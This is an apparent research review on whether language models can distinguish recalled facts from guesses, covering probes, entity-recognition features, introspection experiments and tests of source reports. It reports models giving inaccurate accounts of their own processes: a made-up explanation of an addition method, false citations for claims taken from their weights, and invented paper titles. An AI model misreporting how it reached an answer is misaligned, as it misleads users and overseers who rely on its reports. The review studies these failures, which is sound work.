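The PRISM set for exact recall contains only correct answers, so it can't be used to study what happens inside a model when it draws on stored knowledge but gets the fact wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues examined such errors in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They gave each model 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorted the wrong answers by what happened when they blocked attention from the subject's name.

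If $P$ is the model's distribution over next tokens in normal use and $Q$ is the distribution after blocking, they measure the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking the name makes no difference. Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" illustrates an associated error, because Obama's name and Chicago appear together so often. An unassociated error would be "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has stored nothing useful. (The paper's matching example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there, but studied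 in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. That share was about 29% for the most popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and close to zero for the least popular. Well-known people probably come up more often in chatbot users' questions than in a random sample from Wikidata, so associated errors may make up more than 16% of the errors users see.

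The researchers then tested how well five signals separate correct answers from each type of error. The first three rows of the table show probes trained on internal activity, and the other two show single numbers. All values are AUROCs.

| | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
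| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All of these signals separate correct answers well from unassociated errors but poorly from associated ones. A signal that tracked truth would separate them from both, so these signals seem to track whether the model is using something it has stored about the subject. Cheang and colleagues draw the same conclusion. It explains why probes for correctness can score well on average, since most errors in a typical test involve obscure subjects that the model has stored little about.

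Some of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject, so they were bound to find a strong flow of attention from it. Other measurements depend less directly on the sorting. The state at the subject's name was about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, and slightly weaker for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the states at the last token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within both the correct answers and the associated errors, compared with 0.5 within the unassociated errors. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1.) When a model uses what it has stored about a person, its state becomes specific to that person. Without such information, prompts about different people's birthplaces produce similar states.

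Refusal training gave a matching result. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors before the training, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which was close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained another copy to decline questions with associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

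These figures suggest that training may not teach a model to withhold all its false answers, but they are less discouraging for source reports. If internal activity reflects the use of stored associations, a model might be able to learn to say when it has nothing stored about a person, even if it couldn't tell whether the associations it does have are misleading it.

Cheang and colleagues divided the wrong answers by the blocking test but left the correct answers in one group. Since the threshold is the average for correct answers, a fair number of those must fall below it. By the standard applied to errors, they would count as unassociated, which may mean that the model guessed and was lucky. The trained model declined to give 29.5% of the correct answers, and some of these could be lucky guesses, in which case declining was reasonable. Sorting the correct answers by the same test would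 show whether they were.

### Associated errors and misremembering

An associated error resembles what Robins calls misremembering, because it depends on something the model retained. If a model had stored nothing about Obama, nothing would particularly lead it to name Chicago. An unassociated error looks more like what Robins calls confabulation.

But misremembering requires a trace of what the person is trying to remember. When the model answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, it may have retained nothing about his birth, only that he lived and worked there. That is closer to what John Dean did when he moved things from one meeting with Nixon to another. An associated error could also come from a stronger association overriding a real trace of the right fact. Blocking attention from the name can't distinguish these possibilities, since it removes everything the model knows about Obama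 at once.

Blocking the subject also hides the name itself, so a model's guess of "Sweden" from a Swedish-sounding name could change a great deal. "Associated" errors may therefore include some reconstructions from a schema for names, alongside errors that draw on stored facts about the person. The PRISM results give some reason to doubt this, since blocking the subject hardly affected the heuristics items, but those items include guesses prompted by the wording of the sentence as well as by the name.

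To find out what causes an associated error, researchers could train one copy of a model on an invented person's birthplace and workplace, and other copies on only one of the two. If the model wrongly gives the workplace as the birthplace only when its training included the workplace, the error comes from that association. If it makes the error more often after training on both facts than on the workplace alone, the trace of the birthplace may also contribute.

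### Recognizing a name

Models also seem to have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few active features from a long list. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest.

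Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown" as a basketball player, to the film "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best such features were in the middle layers. The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models were trained, as a check that didn't depend on the models' answers. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often.

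Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features during an answer, which few probing studies do. The method adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the model's internal state $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer. These are heavy interventions, since the added vector was about twice as large as the state it changed, but random features had no comparable effect, which suggests that the vector's direction matters as well as its size.

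They also found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made attention heads in later layers attend less to the name, especially the heads that retrieve facts about it. This may be how the feature affects recall. The result fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that unassociated errors depended little on the subject.

Refusing appears to be the default in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active when a question arrives, and features for familiar names switch them off. This can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar, the model made up a title. Many invented references may arise this way, because users often ask about researchers whose names are familiar to a model but whose papers it can't recall.

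In another example, the same model used two routes to reach one answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a more general route from the word "sport" to the names of sports. If this is common, "recalled" and "reconstructed" may describe how much each process contributed to an answer, and a source report would have to be a matter of degree.

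Recognition also had only a weak effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features moved this answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. A model can therefore have an accurate internal signal and still give an inaccurate report.

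### Signals about the fact itself

A model can recognize a name and know the person's profession but not their birthplace, so recognition alone is not enough to judge an answer. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B got some facts right and others wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 names. They trained probes to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether it could produce the specific fact that came next. The average AUROC was about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models and 0.85 for the largest Pythia model, but only 0.55 for the smallest Pythia model.

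The definition of a known fact is very loose, however. A fact counts as known if more of its tokens are in the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse holds. The right birthplace could easily be in the top 500 along with hundreds of other cities, even if the model has retained nothing about the person. The probe therefore separates answers the model ranks as at least remotely plausible from those it ranks as very implausible. This is useful to know before the model answers, but it is far from enough to distinguish recall from a good guess.

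Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors, again before the answer begins. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model was active on news text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is interesting because nobody trained the model to have it, but the score is modest, and the test measured whether answers were correct rather than whether they were recalled or guessed.

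Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) made a more carefully matched comparison in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They asked Llama 2 7B for the same fact in several wordings and selected facts that it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

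The researchers translated the model's state at each layer into the word it would produce if it stopped there. When the model answered correctly, the right word was the top candidate at some layer in 78% of cases, compared with 31% when it answered incorrectly. In correct answers, the word's probability typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. A classifier trained on how the output word's probability changed across the layers detected wrong answers with 88% success.

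Comparing two attempts at the same fact rules out the fame of the subject as an explanation, which is an advantage over most of these studies. The wordings still differ, and some may lead to errors more often than others. In a hand-sorted sample of the errors, only about half named a wrong person, place or thing, and the rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, like the answer about Barrow. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting that the model is about to write "not" instead of the name of a profession.

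### Whether a model's own states have an advantage

A probe that detects something about how a model arrived at its answer should work better on that model's internal states than on another model's. If it doesn't, it may only be detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each model, they trained probes to predict which questions it would get right, using either its own internal state after reading the question or another model's.

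On the full question sets, a model's own states did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's states did. Gemma's states were often at least as good as Llama's own at predicting whether Llama would be right. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal of Gemma's own success would also usually predict Llama's.

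The researchers therefore looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions than the other model's states, for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. Using a model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. In mathematics, the models' own states had no advantage, even on questions that only one model got right.

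This difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the signal concerns memory. Any competent model can judge how hard a mathematical problem is, because that depends mostly on the problem, but whether a model remembers a singer's birthplace depends on what that model stored. Still, the advantage is too small to be useful in practice. The differences Ashuach and colleagues report imply that a model's own states predicted its correctness on these questions with an AUROC, averaged over layers, of only about 0.50 to 0.57.

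The comparison may also be unfair to the other model. A probe on Gemma's states learns that signs of Gemma's success usually go with Llama's success, but it is tested only on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. This would exaggerate the gap. But this could happen only if Gemma's states contained information about Gemma's own success, so the objection is more about the size of the effect than about whether models have such information.

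### What the probes may be reading

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, even if that isn't what the researchers intended. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three public tests meant to require deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3 14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

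The probe could equally have been identifying the test. The examples of each type of reasoning came from a different test, with its own vocabulary and style, and one test offered two options per question where the others offered four. The researchers removed the part of the model's states that they could predict from the source of the question, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

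This fall doesn't show that the model lacks separate states for different types of reasoning. Removing what the source predicts amounts to subtracting each test's average state. Since all the deductive questions came from one test, the subtraction would also remove any average difference due to deduction itself. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal. These three tests therefore can't establish whether the model has separate states, whatever the probe's accuracy.

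The same worry applies to *Guess or Recall?*. Dentan and colleagues define a guessed passage by the overlap between its opening and its continuation, so a simple program that compares the two halves could tell guessed from recalled passages without using a model. The attention grids show the same overlap as diagonal lines. One could test whether the grids contain anything more by giving the classifier attention weights from a model that never trained on the passages. If the classifier still separated the two groups, it would be detecting differences in the text rather than signs of recall.

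PRISM uses invented and famous names for the same purpose as Sahoo and colleagues' three tests. In the study of associated errors, the probe may be partly detecting how well known the subject is. Wikipedia page views alone separated Llama's correct answers from its unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. The failure on associated errors is harder to explain by fame, since those subjects are about as well known as the ones the model got right.

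Instead of using classifiers, some researchers have tried to translate internal activity into ordinary language. These descriptions could in principle indicate that a model was retrieving a birthplace or choosing among likely ones. Ashuach and colleagues summarize two 2025 studies with contrasting findings. Belinda Li and colleagues found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models could. Millicent Li and colleagues argued that such descriptions often come from the describing model's existing knowledge, since it can score well on the standard tests without access to the activity. An explanation that an answer "came from memory" could itself be a reconstruction, so these descriptions need the same controls as a probe.

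### What a convincing probe would need

To rule out these alternatives, researchers would have to compare recalled and guessed answers to the same questions, with the same wording and result. This is nearly impossible with ordinary training data, but researchers could do it with invented people. Suppose models A and B are trained on texts that mention 1,000 invented Swedes equally often, and that the Swedes' birthplaces are spread evenly over five towns. Model A's text gives the birthplaces of the first 500, and model B's text gives those of the other 500.

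Model A should usually name the right town for someone in the first group, while model B can only guess and will be right about a fifth of the time. For around 100 people in each group, both models will therefore give the same correct answer, one because it learned the town and the other by luck. The name is equally familiar to both models, so a probe that separates the learned answers from the lucky ones can't be relying on the text, the name or the truth of the answer. The labels would come from controlled training, as in counterfactual memorization.

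The probe could still be relying on confidence, because model A would put far more probability on Uppsala than model B. To control for this, the training text could also state that everyone in a certain family was born in Uppsala, without listing each member's birthplace. A model that learned this rule would infer the town with high confidence. A probe for recall should distinguish this inference from a birthplace the text stated directly, even when the model assigns both the same probability. It should also mark a false birthplace as recalled if the training text contained it.

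The researchers would then have to change the signal and see what happens to the answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did with names. If the model uses this signal for recall, suppressing it should spread model A's answers about its 500 people over the five towns but leave its inferences about the family unchanged. Changes of equal size in random directions should not have this effect.

Finally, the probe would have to work on kinds of facts it wasn't trained on. The probes for errors in references mostly failed this test in Qwen. A probe that worked only for birthplaces in five Swedish towns would show that recall and guessing can differ inside a model, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to trust a page number.

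## Tests of what models say about the source of their answers

Most users can't run a probe on a chatbot, but they can ask it whether it remembered a page number or guessed. The reply is generated text, like the page number, so it could also be wrong. Experimenters therefore need to know what would make such a reply trustworthy and test models against that standard.

### What an honest source report must do

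In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out criteria for a model's description of its own internal state, and they apply equally well to source reports. A report must be accurate, and it must also depend on the process it describes, which Lindsey calls grounding. A model that replies "I recalled it" whenever someone asks how it knew a capital city will nearly always be right, but its report is not grounded, because it would give the same reply about a capital it had guessed.

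The model's report about the source of its answer also has to depend on its internal activity, not on the visible text. A model could reread its answer, notice that it gives page numbers for an obscure paper, and conclude that it probably guessed. That conclusion may be useful, but anyone reading the conversation could have reached it.

Lindsey also requires that the model register a fact about its state before putting it into words. A model with a strong tendency to write "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on this point, but someone deciding whether to check a page number doesn't need to know whether the model meets this requirement.

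In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model's own explanation was inaccurate. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method but probably none of what its own circuits do. The explanation looks like a reconstruction from general knowledge, and a model that claims to remember a fact from a paper's abstract could be doing the same thing. This single example from a small, older model shows that such explanations can be wrong, but not how often they are.

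### Document or memory

Afendulev and colleagues came closest to directly testing source reports. Four open models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. The researchers edited the model's cache between the answer and the source question. The cache holds the internal results of processing earlier text, which the model uses to write each new token.

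Replacing the document never changed a model's report of where its answer came from, though it should have if the model produced that report by rereading the document. In one condition, a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the cached document with a sentence about another country. The model could quote the new sentence but still reported that its answer came from the document.

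They also copied the cached states for the question and answer from one run into another. The model had answered "Paris" in both runs, but it had read a document containing that answer in one and a sentence about snow in the other. Every report of the answer's source changed to match the run the states came from, although the document and the words of the answer stayed the same.

These reports clearly depend on internal states that formed while the model was answering, but it is less clear what those states show. When the document says "Paris", the model could still take the answer from its weights. Afendulev and colleagues expected the report "context" in this case without establishing which source the model used. They acknowledge that the states may show that the document contained an answer, rather than that the model used it. Some evidence connects the states with use. When the researchers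 changed the same kind of state while the model was answering, the answer switched between the document's version and the model's own in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the change.

The study can't show how accurate source reports are in general, because the researchers analysed only runs with the expected answer and source report. It also uses one category for everything that comes from the weights. If a model guessed "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren's name, it would be right to report "knowledge", but the user wouldn't know that it had guessed.

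Probes can identify the same two sources. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, a linear probe reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes, and was right 92% to 99% of the time on two other sets of questions. The training examples either included the answer in the text or withheld it, so the probe may be detecting whether the answer was available there rather than whether the model used it.

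### Citations to passages the model did not use

A citation is a source report too, since readers take it to mean that the claim came from the cited page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this with six open models that answered questions from five retrieved passages. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages, and asked again. If the passages now date an event to 1985 and the model still gives the original 1962, the date must have come from its weights.

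Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from the weights. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages (93% to 98%). The citations for claims from the weights were false, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage.

Much of this is due to the prompt, which included two worked examples with citations and gave the models no way to mark a claim as remembered. The result shows that these citations don't indicate where a claim came from, but it doesn't show what the models would have said if asked about the source. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the number from the passages, added the one it had learned in training, and objected that the source seemed wrong. This is a fairly good source report, given without being requested, and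 the other models hardly ever produced one.

The share of claims that came from the weights also depends on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 4.6% for shifts of two to five years to 16.3% for shifts of more than a century, probably because the passages became harder to believe. When the passages agree with what a model has learned, as they usually do, the answer could come from either source, and the method can't show which.

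Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the false citations. A program that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance, even though the cited passages contradicted the claims. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79. But these methods mostly measure whether the model already knew the number. Qwen2.5 7B could have produced 220 of the numbers without the passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. So showing that an answer was in the weights does not show that the model took it from there.

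### Who supplied the word

A related problem is telling one's own contributions from other people's, which psychologists study as reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human experiment for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The model either copied the second word of a complete pair or made up a partner for a single word. It then had to say whether the second word was its own or supplied. The pairs came from DRM lists.

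When the question came right after the word, the models correctly identified their own words every time. They were less accurate on supplied words, partly because they sometimes failed to copy them. In one condition, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63.2% of trials. If a model substitutes its own word and then labels that word as its own, the answer is arguably right, but the scoring counts it as an error.

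In the second experiment, the models went through ten or twenty pairs before the first source question. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76.34% of the supplied words but only 38.46% of their own. This looks like better memory for supplied words, but it mostly reflects a tendency to answer "supplied". A model that gave this answer three times out of four, whatever the word, would get 75% of supplied words right and 25% of its own. To separate this kind of bias from a real ability to tell the words apart, psychologists use

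$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that a model labels as its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it labels as its own, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A score of zero means the model can't distinguish its own words from supplied ones. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored about 2.0 after ten pairs.

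Telling the models after each answer whether they were right removed the bias on average, but it left accuracy at about 57% for both kinds of word. Gemma 3 12B became worse than chance, with a score of −0.95 after ten pairs. After the delay, the models' confidence ratings had essentially no relation to whether they were right. With feedback, Llama 3.3 70B got better at identifying the source after ten pairs, but it tended to be more confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones (AUROC 0.34).

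People who do closely related tasks also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw, and can be just as sure when they are wrong. The causes may differ, though, because the models could in principle look back through the conversation to see who wrote each word. The researchers left the software's context length limit at its default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of some longer conversations. The experiment tests how well models keep track of their context and doesn't involve recall from the weights.

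### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested more generally whether models have any access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second letter of the country they would name if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then trained another model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. If both relied only on patterns in these examples, the first model should predict its own behaviour no better than the second model does.

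Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's answers levelled off at about 35%. Training GPT-4o on another model's answers changed its behaviour. Although this training included no new examples of self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%).

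Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior was limited to short answers. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would give the model access to what it would answer, but not to how it produces that answer. For example, the second letter of "Uppsala" is the same whether a model recalled the word or guessed it. A model could perhaps also simulate the probabilities of its possible answers, and the trained models predicted fairly well how often they would give each one. But a source report based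 on these probabilities would be a report of confidence, which can't reliably separate recall from reconstruction.

### Planted concepts

Lindsey tested whether models notice direct changes to their internal activity. To obtain a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

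Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

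The ability is fragile. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept. Successful replies also contained details nobody could check, such as how the concept "felt", and Lindsey warns that the models may have made these up.

In another experiment, which is closer to a source report, Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to its activity before that point. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, much as the models in the cache experiment reported a source that matched theirs. Such a report can also be wrong, since the model claimed a word it had not chosen.

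### How much an outsider could work out

Critics argue that many apparent cases of self-knowledge don't require access to internal states. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Song and colleagues (2025) propose counting a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. They found that some apparent successes fail this test.

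Singh and colleagues applied a similar test to an experiment on conflicts between memory and context. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models false statements, for instance that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned, they measured how strongly each of the competing answers was present in its internal states:

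$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $g$ is the model's reasoning, $|g|$ is its length in tokens, and $L$ is the number of layers. $\psi$ is 1 if the researchers could decode answer $b$ from the state $h_i^\ell$ at step $i$ and layer $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of states that contained the answer.

Yalon and colleagues divided these shares into three levels, gave the models labelled examples, and had them predict the level for new questions. The models often did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor and report how strongly each answer is present. If so, a model might be able to report whether memory or the context was dominant.

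Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only two names, the subject of the question and the false answer, in the form that enters the network. The table shows how often the model and the classifier predicted the right level. Guessing at random among the three levels would be right 33% of the time.

| | Llama 3 70B, answer from memory | Llama 3 70B, answer from context | Gemma 3 27B, answer from memory | Gemma 3 27B, answer from context |
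|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well as the model, even though it had no access to the model's reasoning. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relies on how common the names are, since models recall facts about famous subjects more reliably. The classifier had the advantage of learning from up to 450 examples, while the model had only 30. Still, its result shows that a model could have made these predictions without any self-monitoring.

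They also repeated the injection experiment on open models, adding a condition in which they left the model's activity alone and put an instruction in the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections, as Claude had, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt had been changed. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

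Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. When the test offers two possible answers, "injected thought" is a fair description of an instruction to be obsessed with something. The version with three answers is more convincing, because the instruction was in plain view. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better. Source reports could have the same weakness, since a model might label any unusually uncertain answer a guess, even if it came from a faint but real memory.

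### What happens inside a model when it reports

Several studies from the autumn of 2026 examined how models produce reports about injected vectors. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026) showed models ten labelled words, injected a vector at one word or none, and asked which word, if any, had the injection. On trials with an injection, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right word 44% to 66% of the time, against about 10% by chance.

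A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. When the researchers reset the middle group to its normal activity, the models tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still carried the location of the change. A model can therefore contain the right information and still report no change.

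Injections may also be unusually easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B processed them. The vector was four times as large as the model's typical activity. Early in training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But the probe also scored 37.2% on a network with random weights. A large disturbance seems to leave a trace in any network of this design, so the model only has to learn to report it. The difference between recalling a birthplace and guessing it probably leaves a much weaker trace.

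Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a model's reports about something that training had stored in its weights. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses washing machines by weighing features such as noise and price. The training examples contained only choices and never stated how much each feature mattered. The researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered and compared its answers with the weightings implied by its choices.

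The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could report them accurately. Early in training, its choices matched those preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its choices (0.25). After three times as many training steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything.

The researchers also measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for describing. These parts overlapped more in models that described themselves accurately (average cosine similarity 0.34) than in those that didn't (0.08). Measuring this overlap could become a way to test grounding without checking any of the reports. But the researchers built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the overlap may partly reflect how long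 the underlying model had trained.

### How people compare

Human self-reports have similar problems. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, and Koriat (1997), who argued that people judge how well they will remember something from cues such as familiarity. According to the source-monitoring account, people also infer where a memory came from.

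But an inference can draw on internal evidence. Someone who remembers a speaker's voice, and concludes from this that they heard a word, is relying on a memory that nobody else can observe. Singh and colleagues require that a model represent its own states as such to count as introspecting in the strong sense. A rule that reports tampering whenever internal activity exceeds a threshold would not qualify, even if it were always right. A source report could work like that rule and still be useful, as long as it depended on how the model got the answer and gave users information they couldn't infer from the conversation.

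### Asking models whether they recalled or reconstructed

Few of these experiments involve recall from the weights. Ranjan and colleagues tested memory for words in the conversation, and the injection studies tested reports of something the researchers had planted. Afendulev and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues both included answers from the weights, but didn't separate recalled answers from guesses. The washing-machine preferences were in the weights, but the model had to describe a rule rather than say where an answer came from.

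Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that asks a model whether it recalled or reconstructed an answer and checks the reply against known training data, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Some studies come close. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) trained a model on chosen sentences and counted a sentence as recognized if the model's loss on it was lower than on a new one, but didn't ask the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asks models whether they know certain facts, including invented ones they have just learned, but not how they arrived at them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on supplied text that was in its training data with its activity on text that was not. This comparison can't show whether any particular answer came from memory, a limitation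 stated in the paper's appendix.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the two models proposed for testing a recall probe, which would be trained on the birthplaces of invented Swedes. When both models named the right town, one from training and the other by luck, researchers would ask each whether it had learned the town or guessed it. A third model, trained on none of the birthplaces, could read the same conversations and judge which answers were learned, to show how much can be inferred from the conversations alone.

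As with the probe, questions about the family from Uppsala would show whether a model was merely reporting its confidence. An accurate report would be that the model had worked out the birthplace from a rule.

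## Training and checking methods for honest reports of source

Most models get little training in describing how they reached an answer, so a poor source report may only reflect that lack of training. Researchers have trained models to report the reasons for a choice, their own misconduct, how likely they are to be right, and which document a fact came from. In each case, the training might teach a model to report on the process itself, or only to guess better about it.

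### Describing the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imagined buyers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo. The models then had to state how much weight each buyer gave to five features. The researchers had drawn these weights at random and never showed them to the models. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design for Gregor Samsa's washing machines.

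The models' stated weights correlated with the weights implied by their new choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Copies of the models without this training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about buyers can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new buyers, where the models relied on their own assumptions, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. All these tests involved weighing five features of an option, so they don't show that the improvement would extend to a different kind of report.

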